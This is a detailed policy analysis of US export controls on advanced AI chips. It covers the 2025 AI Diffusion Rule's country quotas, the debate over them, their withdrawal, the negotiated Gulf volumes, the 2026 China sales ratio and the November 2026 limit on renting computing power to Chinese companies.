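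Most of the evidence concerns China. Anthropic cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that American developers had increased their training computation about fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese developers about threefold. If both rates held for three years, the ratio of American to Chinese training computation would grow by a factor of (5/3)³, or about 4.6. Anthropic also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's main constraint.

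This evidence is weaker than it looks. Chinese growth slowed almost a year before the first chip controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot explain all of the difference. The evidence also shows the effect of a near-ban on one country, while the caps limited sales to about 120 others. The caps could help only if clusters in Tier 2 were more likely than those in Tier 1 to end up serving China through theft, resale or rental. That was plausible in Malaysia, where CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data-center capacity by 2027, but it is much harder to argue for Portugal or Switzerland.

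Critics also doubted that the best AI would keep requiring the largest clusters. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed to signs that developers were gaining less from ever-larger training runs and more from "reasoning", in which a finished model does extra computation before it answers. Training text was also limited. One estimate put the world's supply at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already used about 15 trillion. If this shift continued, more companies could reach the frontier, and rules based on the scale of training would not cover them. Barnett's figures, which show training getting cheaper, support the same conclusion.

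This argument was weaker against the quotas than against the 10^26 threshold, because BIS counted chips regardless of how they were used. A country that wanted to run reasoning models for millions of people would have needed enough chips to reach its quota. But operators can divide that work among many buildings and don't need 50,000 chips in one place, so small orders would have become more important.

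Evidence from a Chinese model released in July 2026 supports both sides. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from Moonshot AI. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test of 41 software vulnerabilities, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20. Chinese developers were therefore still behind after almost four years of controls, but close enough to build a model that could break into a weakly defended company.

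Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the location of the cluster that trained it matters much less. At 8 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s. A buyer who placed one small order of 1,700 H100s could have run dozens of copies of the model.

### Whether clusters would have moved abroad

Anthropic warned that cheap energy and foreign subsidies would draw AI infrastructure out of the United States if there were no controls. It compared AI with chip manufacturing, where the American share of world production fell from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and with solar panels, which were invented in the United States but are now an industry dominated by Chinese companies. Chips and electrical equipment were scarce, so Anthropic also argued that companies could not build enough at home and abroad at the same time.

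This concern outlasted the Biden administration. In July 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the secretaries of commerce and state to ask that the rule's planned replacement keep incentives for companies to hold most of their computing power at home (Warren and Rounds, 2025).

Developers had very large plans in Tier 2 countries. The table uses CSIS's figures from early 2025 and assumes that each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, twice what the chip itself draws, to allow for cooling and other equipment.

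| Plan | Capacity | Equivalent in H100s | Multiple of the country quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia: half of the national capacity projected for 2027 | 1.75 GW | 1.25 million | 25 |
| India: Reliance's campus at Jamnagar | 3 GW | 2.1 million | 43 |
| Brazil: Scala's "AI City" | 4.75 GW | 3.4 million | 68 |
| Indonesia: BDx's campus at Jatiluhur, fully built | 500 MW | 360,000 | 7 |
| Gulf: G42/Khazna's planned sites | 406 MW | 290,000 | 6 |

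The Malaysia row counts only half of the country's projected capacity because CSIS reports that nearly half was suitable for the newest Nvidia chips. The other rows are upper estimates, since some of the power would have gone to ordinary servers. Some of the projects might also never have been built. Scala's would have cost more than $90 billion. CSIS says people would normally laugh at such a proposal, but the site was next to an unused 3-gigawatt substation.

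Companies were not leaving the United States in early 2025. The country had more than half of the world's AI data-center capacity. Half of the 18 Tier 1 allies had more than a gigawatt of AI capacity planned, compared with four countries in Tier 2. Microsoft expected to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than half of it in the United States. It argued that foreign data centers also created American jobs, since its suppliers were making generators in Indiana for its sites in Poland.

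Defenders could answer that the caps were meant to prevent a later shift. G42/Khazna planned 5 gigawatts across the Middle East, and Google was considering 3 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, but work on most of the Gulf's largest projects had not begun. A limit would have been much harder to introduce once such sites were running.

The caps might also have moved projects to other allies instead of to the United States. CSIS expected Australia to gain the most, because it had plenty of energy and experienced data-center companies. This would have met Sullivan's aim of keeping clusters in allied countries, but not the senators' aim of building them in the United States.

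According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China controlled about 90 percent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI by 2026. This gave no sign that other countries had taken over the industry in the first year without caps. But the figure counts computing power by who controls it rather than where it is, so an American company's cluster in Abu Dhabi could count as American, even though BIS worried about the location of such clusters.

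### Whether buyers had an alternative

Washington could set terms only if foreign buyers could not get comparable chips elsewhere. The main alternative was Huawei, which makes the Ascend series in China. According to Anthropic, Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while Nvidia's GB200 performs 2,500 trillion and twice as many operations per watt. The 910C therefore has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500, somewhat below the H100's.

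Huawei also could not make enough Ascend chips. CSIS cites a projection that China would produce 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States. By the estimate in the table, Malaysia's plans exceeded its quota by about 1.2 million H100s. Replacing those would have taken about 1.5 million 910Cs, or most of China's projected output, and Chinese companies needed those chips too.

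Some of that output depended on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which had made enough silicon for a million 910Cs despite US sanctions, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Anthropic says only about 20 percent of the 910B chips from Huawei's own supply chain were free of defects. Software was also an obstacle, and DeepSeek reportedly thought Chinese chips and software were years away from being a real alternative.

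Critics mostly accepted that Huawei was behind but expected the caps to help it catch up. Microsoft called the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" and compared its likely effect to Huawei's rise in 5G networks. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that Chinese cloud companies were already expanding abroad, with Huawei opening a data center in Egypt. Customers who could not get American chips might buy worse Chinese ones, and the sales would help Chinese companies improve them.

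Huawei's chips would also have been most competitive in the places that worried BIS most. Anthropic acknowledged that Huawei could match Nvidia's complete systems by using more chips and electricity. The extra electricity use is a serious disadvantage in Ireland or Singapore, where power is scarce, but a much smaller one in the Gulf.

The US government tried to make Huawei's chips a less attractive alternative. On 13 May 2025, the day Commerce gave up enforcing the caps, BIS issued guidance on the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the guidance made clear that people of any nationality were prohibited from using, selling or financing these chips. The prohibition would be harder to ignore for a bank or cloud company that does business in the United States than for a state-owned company with no American business.

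CSIS expected some Tier 2 countries to develop modest chips of their own for industrial work, perhaps using RISC-V, an open standard for processor design, rather than simply choosing between Washington and Beijing. It thought American control would last only as long as switching cost more than complying, the alternatives remained inefficient and China progressed slowly.

This argument therefore depends heavily on how soon AI becomes extremely powerful. If it happens within two or three years, neither Huawei nor an Indian chip designer has time to catch up, and the United States might accept losing some customers and offending allies. If it takes ten or fifteen years, the caps would give other countries a lasting reason to develop alternatives, and American companies could lose sales and influence. Anthropic expected the short timeline, which helps explain why it supported a policy that most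 American technology companies opposed.

### How many buyers the caps would have affected

BIS promised in the rule's preamble to "address only the starkest risks identified at the frontier of AI development". Matthew Borman, a senior BIS official, spoke of "creating paths that enable trusted partners to use this advanced technology". BIS relied on the exemptions for allies, small orders and approved operators to keep its promise. The small-order exemption would even have helped companies in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, which had needed a license for every advanced chip since 2023.

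The Semiconductor Industry Association called BIS's description "simply incorrect" and argued that BIS had imposed a worldwide licensing system on mainstream products, regardless of cluster size or use. Nvidia similarly complained that the rule covered technology already found in gaming computers. Most gaming chips were exempt from licensing, but exporters still had to work out whether the exemption applied.

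The quotas could have constrained more than the four Tier 2 countries that had over a gigawatt of AI capacity planned. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a country would have used up its quota of 50,000 H100s with 70 megawatts. Singapore, which is short of power and restricts new data centers, in 2024 promised the industry 300 megawatts of new capacity. Many countries would not have reached 70 megawatts by 2027, and in those that did, the burden would have fallen mainly on local companies that could not obtain validated status.

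The Semiconductor Industry Association feared that the rule would create a "global oligopoly" of large cloud companies and harm smaller American companies and foreign competitors. It also warned that exporters would apply early for more chips than they needed, to secure a share of the quota or keep competitors out, and that one large cloud company could take a whole country's quota. A single company taking the whole quota was unlikely, because a company that size would normally have had validated status. A rush of early applications was a more realistic danger, although BIS's requirement for purchase orders would have limited it.

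Both sides criticized the exemption for small orders. Glueck thought it allowed so few chips that it was almost meaningless, though the draft he read apparently combined it with limits on each country. Anthropic, which valued an order of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, thought the exemption was too generous and wanted the four departments that reviewed validated operators to set a lower limit.

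The exemption for manufacturing had gaps too. A silicon wafer can pass through factories in several countries before it becomes a finished chip, and the Semiconductor Industry Association feared that BIS would count it each time. In its example, chips with a combined 0.9 million TPP added 2.7 million to the countries' totals. BIS counted only licensed shipments, so the exemption would have prevented most of this repeated counting, but it did not cover repairing or refurbishing chips. Some factories also could not have calculated their chips' TPP, because BIS did not let them rely on figures from designers it had not approved.

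### Security checks without quotas

Microsoft's proposal raises the question of what the quotas added. BIS could have kept the worldwide license requirement, vetted each large buyer and let those who passed buy as much as they wanted. Anthropic described Chinese companies setting up shell companies in third countries, and a Singaporean fraud case involving $390 million of servers. This evidence of smuggling supports vetting without quotas at least as well as it supports quotas, because an official reviewing a license application can refuse a shell company whether or not its country has any quota left.

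CSIS suggests that limiting the total also helps, because officials cannot follow every chip and a smaller supply in Tier 2 leaves fewer spare chips for smugglers to buy. A quota also limits the damage when officials approve the wrong company. But BIS gave every country a separate quota, so restricting honest buyers in Poland did nothing to stop smuggling through Malaysia. Lower limits only for countries with a record of diversion would have had most of the benefit.

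Glueck argued that large clusters are impossible to hide because they draw so much power that "you can see them from Mars". This is a fair point about a single site with hundreds of thousands of chips, but it does not address chips that smugglers have divided among many small sites, or a large, visible data center whose customers are Chinese.

### The same quota for very different countries

Both supporters and opponents of the caps criticized the equal quotas. The Semiconductor Industry Association contrasted India's needs with Luxembourg's. CSIS noted that Tier 2 put Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen. A country also could not earn a place in Tier 1 by improving its export controls.

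Three proposals would have addressed this in different ways:

- The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to use its existing country groups, which already identify low-risk countries for other export controls.
- CSIS proposed a "Tier 2A" for countries with large AI investments that agreed to stronger enforcement, with higher quotas and faster approvals.
- Anthropic wanted countries with good data-center security and export controls to be able to move up a tier.

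Anthropic also wanted stricter terms for countries with a high risk of smuggling. Before such a country could host more than 50,000 chips from American companies, its government would have had to align its export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling and remote access by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. This would have made a country's limit depend on its conduct, but US officials would have had to judge each government separately, which equal quotas did not require.

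### The division of the European single market

The European Commission objected to the Tier 2 status of 17 EU members on the day the rule was announced. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner for trade, argued that selling the EU advanced chips without limits was in America's interest. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

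Members of the European Parliament saw the country caps as a threat to the single market and to the EU's common approach to AI, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) said that BIS was treating NATO allies unequally. The Semiconductor Industry Association counted more than twenty NATO members in Tier 2, but there were 19. Microsoft reported that leaders in countries such as Poland were asking why their countries were in Tier 2, at a time when Washington wanted Europe to buy more American goods.

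CSIS believed a possible explanation was that officials had looked beyond alliances to whether a country's enforcement matched America's, and that they saw some Eastern European countries as diversion risks. But the EU's single market makes such a distinction hard to apply, because goods move between Germany and Poland without customs checks. No customs officer would have seen a German buyer truck servers to Warsaw without US permission, so if Poland was a diversion risk, unlimited sales to Germany were risky too.

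The EU later agreed to security measures as a bloc. A trade deal published in August 2025 included $40 billion of American AI chips and security standards to prevent technology from leaking to "destinations of concern" (Bermingham, 2025, *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*). That money would buy 1.6 million H100s at $25,000 each, nearly twice the combined quotas of the 17 countries, though some would go to Tier 1 members that never had a quota. The US thus obtained a commitment without dividing the EU, but it was also threatening tariffs, so the deal does not show that the EU would have agreed for the chips alone.

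### Publication a week before the handover

BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted it "in secret", and the Semiconductor Industry Association said they had not formally consulted the industry. BIS said in the preamble that it had delayed compliance so that companies could study the rule and comment first. But comments were due on 15 May 2025, the day exporters had to comply. The association submitted its comments a month early so that the new administration would have time to act on them.

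BIS had used the same procedure for its 2022 and 2023 chip controls, and Congress has exempted export controls from the normal requirement to seek comments in advance. Secrecy also has a practical purpose, because buyers who know a restriction is coming can stock up. Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States restricted them. BIS gave up much of this advantage by allowing four months before companies had to comply, and Anthropic said Chinese companies were using that time to stockpile.

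The timing was a bigger problem than the procedure. The caps depended on three years of work by the next administration, which would have had to negotiate with governments, approve operators and count licensed chips. None of its officials had helped to design the system. Some members of Congress also urged Commerce to withdraw the rule or change its basic structure in a letter dated 30 April 2025 (Office of Rep. McCormick, 2025). In BIS's defense, the delay let the new administration make that choice before most companies had to change anything.

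### Forecasts and outcomes

Commerce never enforced the caps, so many predictions about their effects cannot be tested. The table shows the status of the main forecasts as of December 2026.

| Forecast | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule | CSIS | Wrong |
| The rule would shrink the market for US chip companies by 80 percent, to China's benefit | Glueck | Not tested |
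| Tier 2 customers would turn to Chinese suppliers | Microsoft, Semiconductor Industry Association | Not tested |
| A delay would lead to more stockpiling and smuggling | Anthropic | Large cases since, but no measure of the delay's effect |
| Tier 2 countries would turn to open models and try to depend less on the United States | CSIS | Under way, without the caps |
| Extremely powerful AI could arrive in late 2026 or 2027 | Anthropic | Open until the end of 2027 |
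| The United States could come to rely on foreign data centers within three to five years | Anthropic | Open until 2028–2030 |

Glueck's forecast of 80 percent was implausible. Tier 1, including the United States, had more than 75 percent of the world's AI data-center capacity. If the market were divided the same way, Chinese companies would have gained less than a quarter of it even by taking every customer in Tier 2. Future sales might have been distributed differently, but Tier 2 would have had to grow enormously for the forecast to come true.

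Anthropic's warning about smuggling is harder to assess. The later prosecutions and the Megaspeed case fit it, but smuggling was already common before May 2025, and nobody knows how much the caps would have prevented.

Anthropic's forecast about powerful AI, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks, has held up better. Woodward and Rogoyski report that by mid-2026 a preview of the company's most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own. If the rest of the forecast comes true by the end of 2027, the quotas would have covered the years that mattered most. That would strengthen the case for having had limits, but not for giving India and Luxembourg the same limit.

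CSIS's forecast about independence came true, but not for the reason it gave. One of the main replies to complaints about the caps had been that the AI Diffusion Rule still let a country that had used up its quota use the best American models over the internet. In June 2026 Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models off for everyone. Companies and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning.

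Virkkunen responded, in nearly the same words as in January 2025, that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with their neighbors and keep open-weight models in reserve. Most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so a country that keeps them in reserve can reduce its dependence on Washington without buying Huawei chips.

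## How the caps were withdrawn and which quantity limits followed

In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which set the caps, and in November 2026 BIS removed most of the rule's text from the regulations. In between, the US government negotiated chip volumes with two Gulf states, tied chip sales to China to domestic sales, and drafted a new worldwide scheme that it then dropped. The November 2026 rule also introduced a limit on how much computing power foreign data centers can rent to Chinese companies without a license.

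### The announcement of 13 May 2025

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, instructed its staff not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). Commerce argued mainly that the rule would have stifled American innovation by burdening companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Companies and European officials had been making both complaints since January. Neither reason addressed BIS's original argument that the location of large clusters matters.

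The announcement did not change the regulations, because an agency must publish an amendment in the Federal Register to do that, and Commerce only promised to publish one. Commerce also promised a replacement rule, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) pointed out that it did not say when it would issue the rule or what the rule would contain. Law firms described the status of the existing rule differently. Reed Smith wrote that BIS intended to rescind it, while the title of Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) suggested that BIS had already done so.

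BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement: the policy statement on training AI models for Chinese companies, advice to industry on spotting diversion, and the warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. They described what companies should look out for in their customers and suppliers, but did not limit how many chips a buyer could have. A Polish company that wanted 60,000 H100s had been facing a national quota of 50,000 and now faced no limit on quantity.

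### Eighteen months without enforcement

After 15 May 2025, the regulations still required an exporter to get authorization to ship even one H100 to Brazil, but in practice it could ship without a license because BIS had promised not to enforce the requirement. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes the regulations, still had the conditions for validated operators in its copy dated 26 August 2026. In January 2026, BIS amended section 742.6(b)(10), which contained the country allocations, to change its policy on China, but it did not remove the allocations.

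The unenforced text caused a more serious problem for the 2023 license requirement that covered companies from Macau and the D:5 countries wherever they took delivery. BIS first put this requirement in section 744.23. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips, those in entry 3A090.a, into section 742.6 as part of the new worldwide license requirement.

When Commerce stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older one still applied. The confusion affected only the most powerful chips, because BIS had not moved the requirement for the weaker chips in entry 3A090.b.

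On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. BIS was declining to enforce the worldwide requirement only for other customers. It had already implied this in its January 2026 rule on China, which maintained a presumption of denial for these companies. BIS would not have needed a review policy if exporters no longer had to apply.

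NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* said the administration had "left the door open" during the previous year, and reported that it was unclear how many chips exporters had shipped. Export licenses would normally have helped show the number, but exporters who believed they did not need a license had not applied for one.

In BIS's view, the rules had never allowed these exports, so the exporters had broken them. Its guidance referred them to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. Crowell & Moring (2026) advised companies to investigate who ultimately owned their customers, wherever those customers operated. Genuine data-center operators who otherwise followed the export rules could keep using, storing and servicing the chips "until further notice", and BIS did not order anyone to switch them off.

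### What BIS removed and what it kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the formal rescission on 16 November 2026 and published it three days later, at 91 FR 74970. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the rescission as formalizing the May 2025 decision.

The most detailed published list of deletions is in an investor newsletter, Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. According to Gayed, BIS removed:

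- the worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips and the country quotas;
- License Exception AIA for Tier 1 and License Exception LPP for small orders;
- the framework for data-center validated end users in section 748.15, including its limits;
- the control on model weights (entry 4E091), the foreign direct product rule for weights, and red flag 28 for cloud providers.

Morrison Foerster also reports that BIS removed several license exceptions and the control on model weights. According to the firm, BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule. The first is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which covers factories and warehouses in the supply chain. The second is the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which BIS needs to apply its new controls to chips made abroad.

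The UVEU and NVEU categories and their limits no longer exist. In its summary, BIS wrote only that it was rescinding the changes made by the AI Diffusion Rule, which could have meant returning to the October 2024 version of the validated end-user program for data centers. According to Gayed, however, BIS removed the entire data-center framework, so a data-center company can no longer apply for standing approval and needs either an exclusion from the license requirement or an ordinary license.

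### Negotiated volumes for the Gulf

The United States had required licenses for advanced chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia since 2023, so it could set volumes for them without a new regulation. On 15 May 2025, President Trump announced an AI partnership with the Emirates during a visit to Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

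If all of these were GB300s, each with a TPP of about 60,000, the annual total would be 30 billion TPP, equivalent to 1.9 million H100s. That is 38 times the three-year quota the AI Diffusion Rule gave the Emirates. G42's share alone would equal about 380,000 H100s a year, more than an NVEU could have had in the country in 2027.

The first volumes that Commerce itself announced were much smaller. In November 2025 it authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. In the rule's unit, each company's limit was:

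35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

G42's negotiated limit is equivalent to about 133,000 H100s. An NVEU's ceiling at the time would have been 100,000, rising to 170,000 by the second quarter of 2026. The negotiated limit was therefore close to what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed G42 if BIS had approved it as an NVEU.

Commerce did not express the limits in TPP, which left some doubt about their size. "GB300" can refer to a single graphics processor or to a module containing two, and the second reading would double both limits. Commerce also announced no end date, so it was unclear whether the companies could replace old chips without using more of their allowance. The AI Diffusion Rule had settled both points for NVEUs.

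Negotiation let officials consider each buyer's plans and security, which they could not do under equal quotas for India and Malta, but other buyers could not tell what terms they might get. A Malaysian company could have looked up its ceiling for every quarter of 2026 in the AI Diffusion Rule, but it could not find a figure to plan around in the Gulf authorizations.

### The draft that graded orders by size

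In early March 2026, Reuters reported that US officials were discussing a new worldwide framework. The draft reportedly based its requirements on how many chips a buyer wanted. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would have followed a simple procedure. If a buyer wanted 200,000 or more, its government might have had to give security guarantees or invest in AI data centers in the United States. Commerce withdrew the draft in mid-March without publishing it.

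At 60,000 TPP per chip, the lower threshold was equivalent to about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the AI Diffusion Rule's annual limit for small orders. The upper threshold was equivalent to about 760,000 H100s, or 15 times the rule's quota for a single country.

Under this design, buyers in the same country would not have competed for a shared quota. If one Chilean company ordered 50,000 chips, the requirements for the next company would not have changed. But officials would have needed rules for adding orders together. Otherwise a company that wanted 4,000 chips could have placed five orders for 800 and used the simple procedure each time. BIS had dealt with this in the small-order exemption by counting everything that a buyer's corporate group received in a year.

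### A limit on China based on American sales

The rule that BIS published on 15 January 2026 linked sales to China to sales in the United States. It covered chips already on sale in the United States that had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. Exporters could now ask for case-by-case review of shipments to China and Macau, where they had previously faced a presumption of denial.

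To qualify, an exporter had to show that shipments of a chip to China and Macau would stay within half of the shipments to American customers for use in the United States. The law firm Pillsbury calls this a volume cap. As a formula:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers

Both sides refer to the same model of chip. The American total runs from the model's launch to the date of the license application.

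If American customers had received one million H200s by that date, up to 500,000 could have gone to China, with a combined TPP of 7.9 billion. That is ten times the three-year quota BIS had set for Brazil. The comparison is not quite fair because BIS reviewed each Chinese order and could refuse it, but a ratio to American sales still allowed much larger numbers than the fixed quotas had.

Unlike the percentages for UVEUs, the limit in the January 2026 rule is based on cumulative shipments, which never fall. An American cloud company could have exceeded the cap on its foreign share by selling old chips it held in the United States. Under the January 2026 rule, American customers can scrap or resell their H200s without affecting how many can go to China. Once they stop buying H200s in favor of newer models, the limit stops rising. To send one more H200 to China after reaching the limit, Nvidia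 would have to ship two more to American customers.

The applicant supplies the figures. Nvidia could do this easily, but a server manufacturer exporting H200s would need Nvidia's records to know how many had gone to American customers and to China. The rule also does not specify how to treat applications that are pending at the same time. In the example above, three manufacturers could each apply to send 200,000 H200s and argue that their own order was below 500,000, although the three orders would total 600,000. BIS would have to compare the applications to notice this.

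The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required independent verification of the chips' performance but not of the number shipped. Before export, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale had to confirm the TPP and memory bandwidth of the chips in each shipment, which it could do by testing a sample. BIS promised to "routinely confirm" the accuracy of the exporter's other statements by methods it considered appropriate.

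An exporter also had to certify that:

- the sale would not delay any order from an American customer;
- its manufacturing would not use foundry capacity needed for American customers' chips of a similar or more advanced type;
- the buyer had good physical security and checked the identity of its own customers.

If the buyer planned to rent out the chips, the exporter had to list any remote users located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia or five other countries. It also had to verify that nobody would transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS. An American UVEU would not have had to provide a customer list under the AI Diffusion Rule.

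The new policy covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company might therefore get H200s for a data center in Shanghai, but it still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips in Singapore. BIS gave no reason for this difference. It expected about 100 more license applications a year, because exporters are more likely to apply when they have a chance of success.

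### The November 2026 limit on rented computing power

The January rule covered Chinese companies that bought chips, but not those that rented them in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that BIS said in a 2009 opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export. In November 2026 BIS substantially narrowed that position.

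BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule is also one of the first to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term that the president ordered agencies to use.

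Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another D:5 country. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,825 TPP each. BIS reviews applications case by case. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by refusing to ask.

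The rule also applies to chips that are already in a data center. US export rules count a change in how someone uses an item as a transfer within a country. If a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it may need a license even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster points out that this is true even if the operator had no part in the original export. Operators also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

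A data center in Malaysia now needs a license to rent 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, even for inference, because the chips' combined TPP of about 158 million is 13 times the threshold. Six small companies that each rented 1,700 H100s to the subsidiary would need licenses too.

At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers. BIS therefore set the threshold far below what the largest training runs need, perhaps partly because it also wanted to control the running of advanced models, which the AI Diffusion Rule had not restricted. BIS mentioned cyber-espionage and disinformation among its concerns, and both can involve running a finished model many times.

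### How the threshold counts customers and data centers

TPP measures speed, so the threshold has no obvious time period. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for one hour would exceed it, while one that rented 700 for a year would not, although the second could perform about 6,000 times as many operations. A limit on operations per month would be more sensible, but the operator would have to measure and report each customer's use.

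It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined, because BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building, each is below the threshold but together they are above it. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an aggregate for the data center, so a cautious operator would add the two together.

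The same applies to data centers that are linked. BIS treats them as linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to a Chinese customer in Johor, in Malaysia, and another 400 in Jakarta:

2 × 400 × 15,825 = 12.66 million TPP

Each site provides only 6.33 million TPP, but the operator needs a license if the sites are linked. This closes a gap in the small-order exemption, under which BIS counted each owner's chips separately even if the machines were side by side.

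Cloud companies often connect their data centers so that a customer's work can continue if one fails. A large company's sites in several countries could therefore count as one data center under this definition. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This could reduce the total that counts toward the threshold, but it would also let an operator serve a large Chinese customer from several unconnected sites, each with 700 H100s. Using unconnected sites would make it harder to train one large model but would hardly affect running copies of a finished one.

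BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products or videos for users, because it did not consider them the same kind of threat. A Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 H100s in Thailand to recommend shoes without its supplier needing a license. If the retailer also used the chips to train a language model, the exemption would not cover the training, and the operator would need a way to detect it.

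Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. BIS warned that those that continued without one would "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge. That is understandable, since operators had been able to rely on the 2009 opinion for 17 years.

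### License requirements for five more countries

BIS also restored the 2023 license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk of diversion there. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system.

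Most former Tier 2 countries are on neither list. A Portuguese or Polish company without a Chinese parent can again buy any number of advanced chips without a license, as long as it does not rent too many of them to Chinese customers. In the five new countries, BIS can refuse individual orders but has not published a quota.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need a license for the five countries. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an American and a German UVEU would have had the same 7 percent limit in Malaysia. The American company can now build there without that limit, while the German one needs a license. A Malaysian company also needs a license, even for a small order. This exclusion does not cover section 744.24, so an American operator in Malaysia still needs a license to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

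The exclusion requires the supplier, whether an exporter, a reexporter or a company transferring chips within a country, to file reports under section 743.10. According to Gayed, the reports are monthly, starting on 1 December 2026, so BIS will get figures more often than from the half-yearly accounts in the AI Diffusion Rule. But the new reports cover shipments, not the installed base, so BIS would still need information from operators to learn about chips that had failed.

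### The limits compared

The table sets the caps of 2025 beside the later measures. The H100 figures are approximate.

| Measure | Who is limited | Amount | Period | Who supplies the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation (2025 rule) | Buyers with licenses in one Tier 2 country, together | 790 million TPP (50,000 H100s), or up to double with an agreement | 2025–2027 | Exporters |
| Small-order exemption (2025 rule) | Each buyer's corporate group | 26.9 million TPP (1,700 H100s) | Each calendar year | Buyers and exporters |
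| UVEU percentages (2025 rule) | Each approved operator's corporate group | 25% of its TPP outside Tier 1, 7% in any one country there; 50% outside the US for US companies | Continuous | Operators, twice a year |
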